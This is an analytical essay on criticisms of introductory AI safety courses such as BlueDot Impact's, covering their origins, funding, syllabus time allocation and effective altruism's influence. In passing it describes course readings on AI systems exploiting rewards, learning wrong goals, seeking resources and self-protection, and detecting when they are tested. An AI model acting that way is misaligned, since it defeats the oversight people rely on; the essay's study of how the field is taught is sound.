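# Criticisms of how introductory AI safety courses present the field

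## The courses and the field they introduce

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2021, many people have entered the field through introductory courses, which consist of readings and group discussion and are usually free and 5 to 12 weeks long. The best known started in Cambridge, England, as AGI Safety Fundamentals and later became AI Safety Fundamentals. Its successors now run under the name of a non-profit, BlueDot Impact.

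People who design an introductory course also have to decide what the field is. They choose and order the readings, set the exercises and suggest what to do afterwards. Critics inside and outside AI safety think the designers of its introductory courses gave newcomers a partial picture of the field.

### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

The course grew out of a casual reading group in Cambridge that discussed technical AI safety papers. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic concepts. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, noticed the problem and began work with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, on a curriculum to onboard newcomers to that one group.

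Beginners elsewhere had little guidance either. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a conversation. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners couldn't tell the important ones from the half-baked. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask. Demand was still growing because of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA had promoted AI safety as a pressing problem for some years without giving interested people much to do about it.

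The organisers tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and were planning a larger local round when the pandemic began, so Erwan opened applications online. About 230 people from around the world applied to the second round. One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, who led the discussions. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran it and offered the next round's facilitators $1,000 each.

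Early doubts about the course differed from current criticisms. Some people already in the field thought serious newcomers could find the source material themselves, as they had. Others feared the course would spread the idea of AGI and inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. The organisers replied to the first group that even able people waste a lot of time assembling their own curriculum. They took the second worry more seriously, but found it less pressing once ChatGPT had put AGI regularly in the news.

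The team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation in August 2022, according to BlueDot's *Who we are*. In its founding announcement, BlueDot said it aimed to increase the number of people working on the world's most pressing problems, and described courses that prepare participants for "high-impact careers". The team had also run a course on alternative proteins. BlueDot openly does field-building, the deliberate work of bringing people, money and institutions into a research field. On its page for *Technical AI Safety*, it describes itself as "a talent pipeline, not just a course" and says it has raised $71 million. A large part of that came from Good Ventures, which lists a grant of $25.6 million over three years, recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

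### A week on the course

Ngo's archived 2022 curriculum describes the course in its early years. It ran for eight weeks, with an optional week beforehand on machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Organisers sorted participants into groups of four to six people with similar prior knowledge. Each week, participants prepared for about two hours and then met a facilitator for an hour and a half. Roughly the first half of the course covered the reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

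Week 2, on goals and misalignment, had four core readings. The first collected cases in which an AI system exploited a badly chosen reward, the score that training pushes a system to increase. The second reported experiments in which a system trained on the right reward still learned the wrong goal. The third, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that almost any goal would give an AGI reason to seek resources and protect itself. The fourth, a paper by Ngo himself, discussed how such problems might arise in modern neural networks. Participants also chose one exercise, such as devising a test of whether a neural network plans ahead internally, or describing what it would look like for a language model to have learned a goal that goes wrong in new situations.

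Ngo supplied discussion prompts for the meeting. One was about whether a chess program has the goal of winning, and whether companies and countries have goals in the same sense. Another was about a 2018 definition by the researcher Paul Christiano, who called an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Ngo asked the group whether "wants" should mean what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection, and what alignment with a whole group of people could mean.

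Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Even an aligned system can cause harm if its operator wants something terrible or if it makes a mistake. Alignment is therefore one part of AI safety, though it took up most of this curriculum.

After the seventh week participants had several weeks for a project of their choice, which they presented at a final session.

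By 2024 the meetings had become much more structured. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) divides each 110-minute session into timed activities. In the opening session on AI, the group has to agree on a plan for a scenario in which a secretive company will release a powerful new system in 24 hours. A week later, participants spend five minutes voting, on gut feeling, on six disputed statements, including that good AIs will protect us from bad AIs and that people will not hand over control to systems they do not understand. Pairs then spend ten minutes looking for the beliefs behind their different votes, and the whole group spends another fifteen. In the second half, participants teach each other cases of misalignment that they researched beforehand. A critic who has looked only at the readings has missed this part of the course, because a reading list does not show what happens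 in these activities.

### What is on offer in 2026

BlueDot now runs four courses, three on AI and one on biosecurity. All are free and online, and participants can take them over several weeks or in one intensive stretch.

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours. For each of its five units, participants read and write for three hours and then join about eight peers for a two-hour video call. In the autumn 2026 outline, the units cover, in order, the race to build AGI, the causes of AI progress, the ways it could do harm, strategies, and a personal plan. The outline lists loss of control over AI systems, authoritarianism and biological misuse as harms.

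BlueDot Impact aims its 30-hour, six-unit Technical AI Safety course at researchers, engineers and people early in technical careers. Participants study how developers train models on human feedback, how researchers try to read a network's internal workings, and how evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. They also study AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. The project is now a separate programme that participants apply to after the course.

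BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is the longest of the courses, at about 40 hours, with four to five hours of preparation for each of six discussions. It covers the policy and institutions that shape how companies develop and deploy the most capable systems.

It is hard to tell how many people have taken these courses. BlueDot Impact's own history lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The 3,500 is probably a running total, since BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation* gives the same number for everyone trained up to that point, across 110 countries. An older figure of over 2,000 counted only graduates of its AI safety courses.

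BlueDot Impact's 2026 figures for how many people it has taught do not agree. A summary file copied in July listed "over 5,000 professionals" trained since 2022. By November the homepage listed more than 10,000 alumni, and in early December the AGI Strategy course page included both that figure and a total of 12,000 people trained. It seems more likely that the file was out of date than that the total doubled within four months. The recent totals also include people who took biosecurity courses, and they start in 2022, which apparently leaves out the 2021 EA Cambridge cohorts. Ten thousand is a reasonable round number for everyone BlueDot had taught by late 2026, but not for people who finished an AI safety course.

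### One reading list, many courses

Even an exact total would understate the material's reach, because other groups teach it too. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) makes reuse "largely permissionless". Anyone may adapt the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents, provided they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as official.

AI Safety Montréal based two courses on BlueDot's curricula in the autumn of 2026. Its *AGI Strategy course* takes 10 to 12 people through BlueDot's five units in person, on five Monday evenings. One core reading is Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019), which Ngo had already assigned in 2021. The group's *Frontier AI Governance course* follows BlueDot's September 2026 curriculum in the same way. In Toronto, TAISI (2025) introduced its fellowship's reading list as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course.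 *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, for about nine people a week, which the organisers also built from BlueDot's materials. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* (2025) announces a shared programme for many local groups, with BlueDot's curriculum as the governance track and a different text, the AI Safety Atlas, as the technical one.

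Student groups at Harvard and MIT changed more. As they explain in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, they moved all the reading into the meetings, lengthened the meetings to two hours, and dropped the projects and the material on governance. Ngo helped with the adaptation, and the organisers recommended it to other in-person groups. The MIT group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), still runs an eight-week programme under the old name. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes term-time sections of about ten people with two facilitators, dinner and no work between meetings. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) again includes a week on governance, now covering tort law and American export controls, and devotes other weeks to topics that hardly existed in 2022.

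One curriculum author in Cambridge or London can determine what a student in Toronto reads. How long the effect lasts depends on the local organisers. Some copy the whole reading list, and others keep little more than the course's name and format.

### The field's divisions

People who work on alignment disagree about where to start. Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning. If they do, experiments on current models are directly relevant to the problem, and a technique such as training on human feedback is an early version of a solution. Agent foundations is theoretical work that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what goal-directed systems are and how they behave. One of its standard puzzles concerns an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, unlike a chess program, which is separate from the board. In the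 2022 curriculum, agent foundations shared a week with governance and careers.

AI ethics is a different research community, concerned mainly with bias, surveillance, labour, accountability and other social effects of AI. Much of its work deals with present harms, meaning the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match. AI Safety Fundamentals drew this distinction itself when it told applicants to its *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a five-day version of the alignment course, that the course would focus mainly on catastrophic risks from future systems and would not cover all AI risks and ethical concerns.

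The gravest of those are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Concern about them often goes together with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and many effective altruists are longtermists. But existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism are distinct. Someone may fear extinction purely for the sake of people alive today, and many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare rather than AI. Critics and defenders of the courses both tend to conflate the three.

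Much of the published criticism is about AI safety as a field, or about effective altruism, and never mentions a course. It applies to a course only where the organisers have passed on to their students what the critic dislikes.

Critics make five main objections. Some argue that the courses reflect effective altruism's priorities, which newcomers then mistake for the field's own. Others object that the courses leave out AI ethics and the harms that AI does now. Some also say the courses present premises that informed people dispute as if they were settled. Researchers who favour theory add that newcomers learn to equate alignment with work on today's machine learning. Finally, although some critics find the courses too preoccupied with disaster, others argue that they say too little about catastrophe.

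## How a syllabus frames a field

All five objections are about framing, the picture of a field that students take away from a course. Anyone with the course materials can check much of it by looking at which topics the designers included, how much time each topic gets, what the designers assumed without argument, what the exercises require, and where students go afterwards.

It makes sense to check how much time a syllabus gives each topic as well as which topics it lists, because a listed topic can still get almost no attention. BlueDot Impact's *Governance 2023*, which ran alongside its alignment course, offered students resources for examining two strategies: gaining a lead and using it to reduce risks, and expanding the "cautious coalition", perhaps through treaties. It covered slowing down AI only in a brief overview, "so that you know what others are discussing". A student would probably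 conclude that slowing down was other people's idea, even though a checklist of topics would mark it as covered.

A syllabus can contain assumptions that are hard to spot. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* introduces the technical course by mentioning "open questions about how we build AI systems that are controllable". Those questions do not include whether to build such systems at all. Leaving that out may be sensible in a technical course, since companies are building them anyway, but it means the designers decided the matter before the course began.

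Exercises can reinforce an assumption, because students supply the argument themselves. One exercise in the 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* concerns the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these show that no learning method beats all others when you average over every possible problem, and some people conclude that general intelligence is a meaningless idea. Ngo replied in the exercise that an AGI only has to do well on problems that could plausibly occur in a universe like ours, then asked students for three ways in which those problems are a narrower set. The reply is good, but students practised defending it without being asked to look for its weak points. In another exercise, Ngo left the answer open, asking what stops profit-seeking companies from misbehaving catastrophically and which of those mechanisms would or wouldn't work on AI systems that seek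 influence.

Students also learn from a course's career advice which jobs count as working on the problem. The 2023 alignment course ended with 55 minutes of reading on careers and projects. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 9* were a guide to alignment careers, a piece on analysing AI research for its effect on existential risk, and a summary of how to plan a "high-impact career". On its current technical course, BlueDot Impact also looks for promising participants and introduces them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. It suggests joining safety teams at AI companies, taking research fellowships or technical policy jobs, or starting something new.

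### Limited scope, bias and indoctrination

Every introductory course frames its field, because nobody can teach a whole field in eight weeks. Critics who object to a course's framing usually suspect a more specific fault, and it matters which fault they suspect.

Leaving topics out of a course is fairly harmless if students know about it. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants to its AI Alignment Fast-Track that the course focused on catastrophic risks. It also sent policymakers to its governance course, and warned engineers who wanted standard techniques for safer systems that this course was about new research. Applicants who read all this would not mistake the course for a survey of everything that can go wrong with AI. But AI Safety Fundamentals also described catastrophic AI risk as "one of the most important and neglected problems in the world", which is a claim about priorities that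 a notice about scope does not support.

A course is biased if it consistently tilts toward one side of a question that informed people dispute. A biology course that leaves out creationism is one-sided, but it isn't biased in this sense. A test case is *Week 4* of the 2026 programme from MAIA, an MIT student group. The week starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and from instrumental convergence, as Bostrom's point about resources and self-protection is usually called. By the end, students should be able to explain both ideas and say why they are central to concerns about advanced AI. The objectives of *Week 7*, on governance, are for students to evaluate different approaches to legal liability and assess how well American export controls on chips have worked. Students therefore practise judging policies but only have to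 explain the two premises about AI, which makes Week 4 tilted if informed people dispute those premises.

A Harvard course began differently, with two contrasting readings in its first week on the future of AI and the actions needed for safety, according to the student notes in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*. One was by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology.

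A more serious charge is indoctrination, which means getting students to hold a belief in such a way that reasons against it no longer move them. Ngo's discussion prompts from 2022 are a useful test of this charge because they show how the course treats doubt. After an argument that compared AGI to the arrival of aliens with far better technology, Ngo asked "How persuasive do you find this argument?" Another prompt asked for the most plausible ways in which people might never build AGI with transformative effects, and how likely they were. For their project, participants could pick a belief that affected whether they should research alignment at all, and review the strongest arguments and evidence on it.

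Someone set on indoctrination would be unlikely to write these sceptical questions. The questions do not guarantee an open discussion, since a group whose members already agree can get through one in two minutes. But to support a charge of indoctrination, a critic would need evidence from the meetings, such as facilitators who dismiss doubts.

### Bernardi's case for a visible frame

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the original Cambridge reading group and co-founded BlueDot with Erwan, readily accepts that courses frame the field. He thinks making a curriculum essentially means presenting the field's problems as its makers see them, which helps others pick up the makers' model more quickly.

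He thinks a field forms when people think about a problem within broadly the same framework. A course is an excellent way to bring that about, and he sees this as much of what a course is for. He also expects disagreement, because different designers would explain the same field differently and total agreement on a curriculum is impossible. He advises designers to commit to a version anyway, so that others have something definite to criticise and people who know the material can point out the gaps.

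Before AGI Safety Fundamentals, beginners pieced together their own pictures of alignment from forum posts. Those pictures also framed the field, probably in odder ways, but nobody could criticise them because they weren't written down. A written syllabus makes its framing open to criticism, which is a strong answer to anyone who wants a neutral course.

Bernardi's argument is weaker when applied to students. The course is for newcomers, who usually can't tell that a topic is missing from the reading list, though a researcher may notice at once. The argument also relies on course designers hearing the right criticism. Bernardi tells them to collect feedback and keep talking to practitioners, which will catch outdated readings and weak explanations. It is less likely to catch a mistake that most practitioners share, because people who think the whole field has its priorities wrong seldom work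 in it.

### Counting the reading in one course

BlueDot's 2023 alignment course is a good case for counting course time because two records of it survive. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023), by a facilitator who had taken the course in 2021, lists a reading time for each week. The course menus in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* (2023) and *Unit 6* (2023) list times for an archived version.

| Week | Topic | Facilitator's record (minutes) | BlueDot's archive (minutes) |
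|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | 95 | 110 |
| 2 | Badly specified rewards; instrumental convergence | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | Systems that learn the wrong goal | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | Splitting tasks into parts that people can supervise | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | Using AI critics and attackers to find flaws | 90 | 85 |
| 6 | Interpretability: reading a network's internal workings | 100 | 120 |
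| 7 | Governance (the default) | 80 | 94 |
| 7 | Agent foundations (the alternative) | 100 | 100 |

By the facilitator's figures, a student who took the default had 650 minutes of reading, excluding the optional introduction to machine learning. The first three weeks, on why AGI might be dangerous, took 270 minutes, the next three, on technical methods, took 300, and governance took 80, or 12% of the total. Someone who knew the field only from these readings would think that the response to the danger is mostly technical, with a little policy at the end.

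Students chose between a week on governance and a week on agent foundations. Those who chose agent foundations spent 100 of 670 minutes on it, or 15%. The facilitator's own group chose agent foundations, although the facilitator would have preferred governance.

No week of the 2023 course is devoted to present harms, but they could still come up in readings on other subjects. The most likely place is week 1, which includes a long Stanford report on the opportunities and risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The report's later chapters cover inequity, misuse and environmental impact, but students may not have been assigned them. A related reading list includes only pages 3 to 6.

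Week 5 comes closest to the subject matter of AI ethics. In one core reading from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, researchers used one language model to write test questions for another and found offensive replies, leaked personal data and hostile remarks about particular groups of people. AI ethics researchers study these same failures, but the course used them to teach a method of supervising AI and grouped the paper with others on supervising systems more capable than people.

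The governance readings include a proposal for governments to monitor AI development, which covers the effects of systems already in use. The facilitator's list also has a paper on how many jobs language models could affect, but the facilitator probably added it, since it is missing from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* (2023), the archived governance list. That leaves no assigned reading whose main subject is discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. Critics who say that present harms are missing are nearly right about this syllabus, though the harms do appear, mostly as test material for techniques that researchers want for later systems.

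### Two courses from 2026

MAIA's summer 2026 syllabus has different topics in a similar arrangement. Its eight weeks cover, in order, trends and timelines, two forms of misalignment, threat models, control and oversight, interpretability and testing, governance and liability, and research and careers. One meeting in eight (12.5%) is on governance, almost the same share as in the 2023 reading. No week is devoted to agent foundations or present harms.

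The material has changed a lot. Students now study AI control, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of what people do. The organisers revise the syllabus between terms. In spring, MAIA paired interpretability with auditing models for misalignment in one week, and by summer that week included models that can detect when they are being tested.

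Some of this is close to the concerns of AI ethics. The week on threat models has articles on AI surveillance and on AI's effects on democracy, but MAIA lists them as further reading, below the core and recommended texts. The week on governance devotes more space to harm that can happen now, including the law that someone injured by a deployed AI system would need. Students learn why existing law makes it difficult to hold anyone liable for such an injury, and compare negligence with strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it took reasonable care.

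BlueDot's current technical course has no unit on governance or agent foundations. According to the menu in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, students spend nearly three and a half hours on training safer models, and a little over two and a half hours each on testing for danger, interpretability, and limiting harm. In the unit on testing, they choose one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) and spend an hour on how it tests its own models.

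The final unit gives students 110 minutes to choose a focus and an hour to write a one-page document. They now spend slightly longer on their next step than on interpretability. The archived 2023 course had 55 minutes of reading about careers and projects and two hours on interpretability. The comparison is rough because the newer figure includes time for writing, but the change fits BlueDot's description of itself as a talent pipeline.

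Present harms may get a little space at the start. One of BlueDot Impact's opening readings is "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one", a title that suggests something that has already happened. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy before the technical course, and the harms in AGI Strategy are mostly catastrophic. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* include pieces on AI systems defeating humanity, bioterrorism, and small groups using AI to seize power.

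### What the minutes leave out

BlueDot teaches policy in a separate course, so the zero for governance in its technical course does not show that it has lost interest in policy. The 12% from 2023 can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out the parallel governance course. Each count describes a single course, and other students may take a different one or several.

The figures are also approximate. The heading of the facilitator's summary gives a total of about seven hours for all the materials, but the weekly times add up to nearly eleven. BlueDot's archived menu lists 94 minutes for governance, while the unit's own page lists 100. Using the archived times raises governance's share from 12% to 13%, and differences of this size are too small to base an argument on.

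Reading was only part of the course, which the facilitator estimated at about 30 hours in total. In the 2022 version, Ngo expected participants to spend at least 10 hours on their project, almost as long as all the reading in the early-2023 count. A student who chose a policy project could easily have spent more time on governance than on any technical subject. A student who left early might not have studied governance, which came last. Bernardi recalls that about three quarters of BlueDot's participants completed their courses, so some probably left before reaching it.

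The number of minutes a syllabus gives a technique also doesn't show whether the material praises the technique or argues that it will fail. The 2023 course included some critical material, such as an optional week 5 reading on a study in which short AI debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text.

A count also can't show how much time a topic deserves. A critic who calls 12% too little needs a standard to compare it with, such as the share of people in the field who work on governance, the share of the danger that governance could remove, or what a technical beginner most needs to know. These standards would give very different answers, and 12% might be generous for a course that trains alignment researchers.

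A syllabus doesn't show what students came to believe. Bernardi says that most people who took the course had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety. They had therefore started to form a picture of the field before the course began. To find out what the course added, someone would have to compare students' views before and after it, and ideally do the same for similar people who did not take it.

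### Criticising a course and criticising the field

A critic who shows that AI safety researchers neglect surveillance has not yet shown that a particular course passes this neglect on to its students. The course may do so, but showing it requires separate evidence from the course's topics, use of time, assumptions, exercises and suggested next steps. The evidence is fairly good for MAIA, whose organisers covered surveillance only in one week's further readings, which many students will never open.

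Other criticisms of the field apply less well to introductory courses. Even if the field is too confident about when AGI will arrive, Ngo's 2022 curriculum did little to spread that overconfidence. It assigned a forecast that the computing power needed for highly capable AI would come within reach in the next four decades, but Ngo called the estimate highly uncertain and added that most of the course did not depend on strong claims about dates. He also asked groups not to spend too much of their discussion on timelines.

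A course can also have faults that the field lacks. In 2023, some people worked on governance and others on agent foundations. A critic could have no complaint about either kind of research and still object to a course that made students choose between them. This objection doesn't depend on whether the course represents the field accurately, because the course's designers decided to require the choice.

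When the premise does hold, course designers can reply that an introduction should describe a field as it is, including its blind spots, and that critics should take their complaint to the researchers. This reply is less convincing because a course can also influence the field. BlueDot Impact calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field", and some of its students go on to do the research. They may still have the blind spots they picked up in their first weeks when they choose what to work on.

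## The objection that the courses carry effective altruism's priorities

Critics often blame effective altruism for the field's blind spots. To extend this criticism to the courses, they need to show that effective altruists started and funded the courses, that this origin shaped what material the designers chose and whom they recruited, and that students therefore absorb the movement's priorities without seeing anyone argue for them.

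The courses' history with effective altruism is easy to confirm, but the objection depends on what students absorbed, which is much harder to find out. Effective altruists could pay for a course that taught students how language models work and nothing about how to rank the world's problems.

### Who started the courses and who pays for them

EA Cambridge ran the early rounds of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The post *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* announced one of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and included a request for new exercises, prompts and readings. Effective altruists were therefore among the first people with a chance to correct the syllabus.

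BlueDot is now a separate organisation, as defenders can point out, but much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started, has long been a leading funder of effective altruist causes. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* lists a £300,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2023, after earlier support in June 2022. The 2023 grant was meant to enlarge the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,468,511 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. With the $25.6 million from Good Ventures, these grants come to about $28.5 million, or 40% of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised.

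BlueDot still relies heavily on Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Funding has changed more in the rest of the field. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how the field's research directions began and who paid for them, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

These grants don't show that the funder chose any of the readings. The funder also pays for work unrelated to AI, including housing advocacy in Washington. But a funder can influence a course without setting the syllabus, by backing organisers who already share its priorities.

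### The community around the courses

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied effective altruism's influence on the field in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe the field as an epistemic community, a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their account, this community formed when people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk came together, and its recruiting and research now reinforce each other.

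Ahmed's team began its research in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried that soon collapsed along with his exchange. Ahmed explains in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team looked at who did AI safety work and where those people came from. Most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. They also shared a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter of which was core reading on the 2022 course.

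The paper analyses four parts of the community, which Princeton CITP lists in its notice for a talk by Ahmed: online community-building, forecasts about AI, AI safety research, and competitions that offer prizes for work on set questions. The community-building takes place through web forums, where people post research without peer review and quickly build on each other's work, and through career advice. The best-known source of this advice is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that recommends problems according to how important, tractable and neglected they are.

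Introductory courses are not one of the four. The paper comes closest to them in its introduction, which describes an imagined computer science student who joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and ends up building language models at a company. Ahmed and her colleagues call this hypothetical, but close to a path that real people take. They also list "career development programs" among the ways the community spreads its ideas. Their work is good evidence about the setting in which the courses developed, but they didn't test how a syllabus affects the people who study it.

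### Recruiting on campus

Journalists addressed the courses more directly. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, describes AI safety groups that had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within eighteen months. An Open Philanthropy fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. The report lists the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum among the resources that donor-backed organisations gave student leaders, and credits it to an OpenAI employee, evidently Ngo, who had moved to the company.

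Gabriel Mukobi started the Stanford group in 2022. He planned to recruit students broadly and "funnel" the most promising ones further in. That September he emailed Stanford's student mailing list about a for-credit seminar on AI safety. In the email, he wrote about human extinction and a world without disease or poverty, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

Ahmed sees a pattern in omissions like this. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she recalled forum posts in which people advised each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures expected when an industry such as tobacco pays for research.

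Mukobi's email is weaker evidence than it looks. An organiser can invite students to discuss extinction without explaining his own moral philosophy, and most of the students who came would presumably have cared about extinction anyway. The omission matters more if the seminar relied on effective altruist assumptions, or if knowing who was paying would have changed how students read the material. The press report does not establish either, and it is not fully independent of the academic work, since Ahmed told Overthink that her team's research partly inspired the report.

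Judging by the funder's own figures, the recruiting seems to have worked. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey in which people named, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. University groups were the most common at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. The funder has an interest in a high number, but the critics also argue that effective altruist institutions were a common way into this work, and they were. The survey doesn't show whether good arguments, generous stipends or friends drew people in.

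Mukobi's own route included several of these elements. He first heard that AI could wipe out humanity while working on animal welfare, and found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid advances in AI had made the warnings seem more plausible to him.

### Effective altruism's marks on the syllabus

Effective altruism's influence on the courses is clearest where the designers explain why the subject matters and what students should do about it. When AI Safety Fundamentals called catastrophic AI risk one of the world's "most important and neglected problems", it used two of the three tests that 80,000 Hours applies. The phrase "high-impact career" comes from the same vocabulary. BlueDot's founders have also taught AI safety, biosecurity and alternative proteins, a combination that would be unusual for most educational charities but natural for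 people who learned from effective altruism to worry about extinction and farm animals.

Ahmed thinks AI safety no longer passes one of these tests, neglectedness. She told Overthink that the field may have been neglected when 80,000 Hours began recommending it, but that it has since received a great deal of money. If she is right, course designers who still call the problem neglected are repeating a conclusion whose main evidence no longer holds.

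The choice of harms is weaker evidence of effective altruism's influence, because people who have never heard of the movement worry about engineered pandemics and coups. By mid-2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, had publicly warned about advanced AI. Steve Luby, an epidemiologist who co-taught a Stanford class on human extinction, told the Anchorage Daily News reporter that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

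Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the influence goes deeper than the choice of harms. In a 2024 paper introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they attribute the pursuit of AGI to a set of overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper connects these movements' ideals to eugenics.

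Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AGI companies, but not why anyone founded those companies. By Torres's account, two founders of DeepMind had been active in these circles, where people already saw AGI as the most important event in history and expected it to lead to utopia or extinction. Torres says the same ideas strongly influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. The field of AI safety, Torres adds, came out of the same movements, which would mean that the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it started with the same view of the future.

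If so, even a course full of warnings about AGI could teach students that the future of AI is about AGI. But companies are now spending enormous sums to build AGI, wherever they got the idea. For that reason alone, a course designer has to cover it, much as a teacher of Cold War history has to cover communism.

Torres's point about the definition of existential risk is more useful for criticizing a syllabus. Existential risk includes extinction, which almost everyone opposes, but it also includes the loss of humanity's prospects. Torres argues that longtermists take those prospects to mean a particular future, with redesigned humans and settlements in space, and that some would count failing to reach it as an existential catastrophe. A student could agree that extinction is terrible and, without noticing, accept a theory of humanity's purpose. The objection has force against a course that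 uses the broad definition without explaining it, but little against lessons on bioterrorism or AI-assisted seizures of power, since someone with no opinion on space settlement can see why those would be bad.

Torres also concedes that many employees of AGI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close they are to them. The same must be true of many students on a free online course. Ozy Brennan, replying in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and doubts that naming it tells us anything. The label probably doesn't tell us much about a course. It covers both people who want longer lives and people who want to give more to charity, and a reading list could suit either group without having much to do with the other.

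### Whether students see the argument

Students do see an argument that AGI could be dangerous. It took up the first three weeks of the 2023 course, and in earlier prompts Ngo had invited groups to question it.

The critics have a better case on priorities. A student can believe that AGI could be catastrophic without believing that it deserves more attention than climate change, malaria or the harms AI causes now. To get from the first belief to the second, a student has to compare how large the problems are, how much one more person could help, and how many people already work on each. No week of the 2023 syllabus was about that comparison. It came up at the end, with the reading on how to plan a high-impact career, when the course was already advising students on what to do next. In 2022 participants could have made it the subject of their final project, but they weren't required to.

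A course that only teaches a subject can fairly leave out the case for working on other problems, just as medical schools don't make oncologists study the case for cardiology. BlueDot also tries to change what people do with their careers, so it should give students more of an argument about which problem to choose.

People inside the movement have also worried about this. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that newcomers may notice they are confused by an argument and still leave believing its conclusion. The post argues that this is a practical problem because people with a flawed understanding of the risk are likely to produce useless solutions. It also acknowledges that some people might do good work without being able to explain for themselves why AI safety matters. It gives no figure for how often newcomers adopt a conclusion this way.

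BlueDot's own *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants in the first groups to try the new sessions "agreed probably too much" when they voted on supposedly controversial statements. BlueDot tested other statements to prompt more debate. The votes are a sign of uniform opinion, but they don't show whether participants formed their shared views on the course or already held them.

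Ahmed's interviews suggest that people who encounter effective altruism do not always adopt its views. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She has also met people who wear the movement's merchandise but say they just like the community, and who seem to have kept at least some of their own opinions.

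### Monoculture and the origin of ideas

Defenders usually reply, correctly, that an idea's origin doesn't make it false. If Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence is sound, it would be sound no matter who had funded it, and a critic who wants to reject it has to find a mistake in it.

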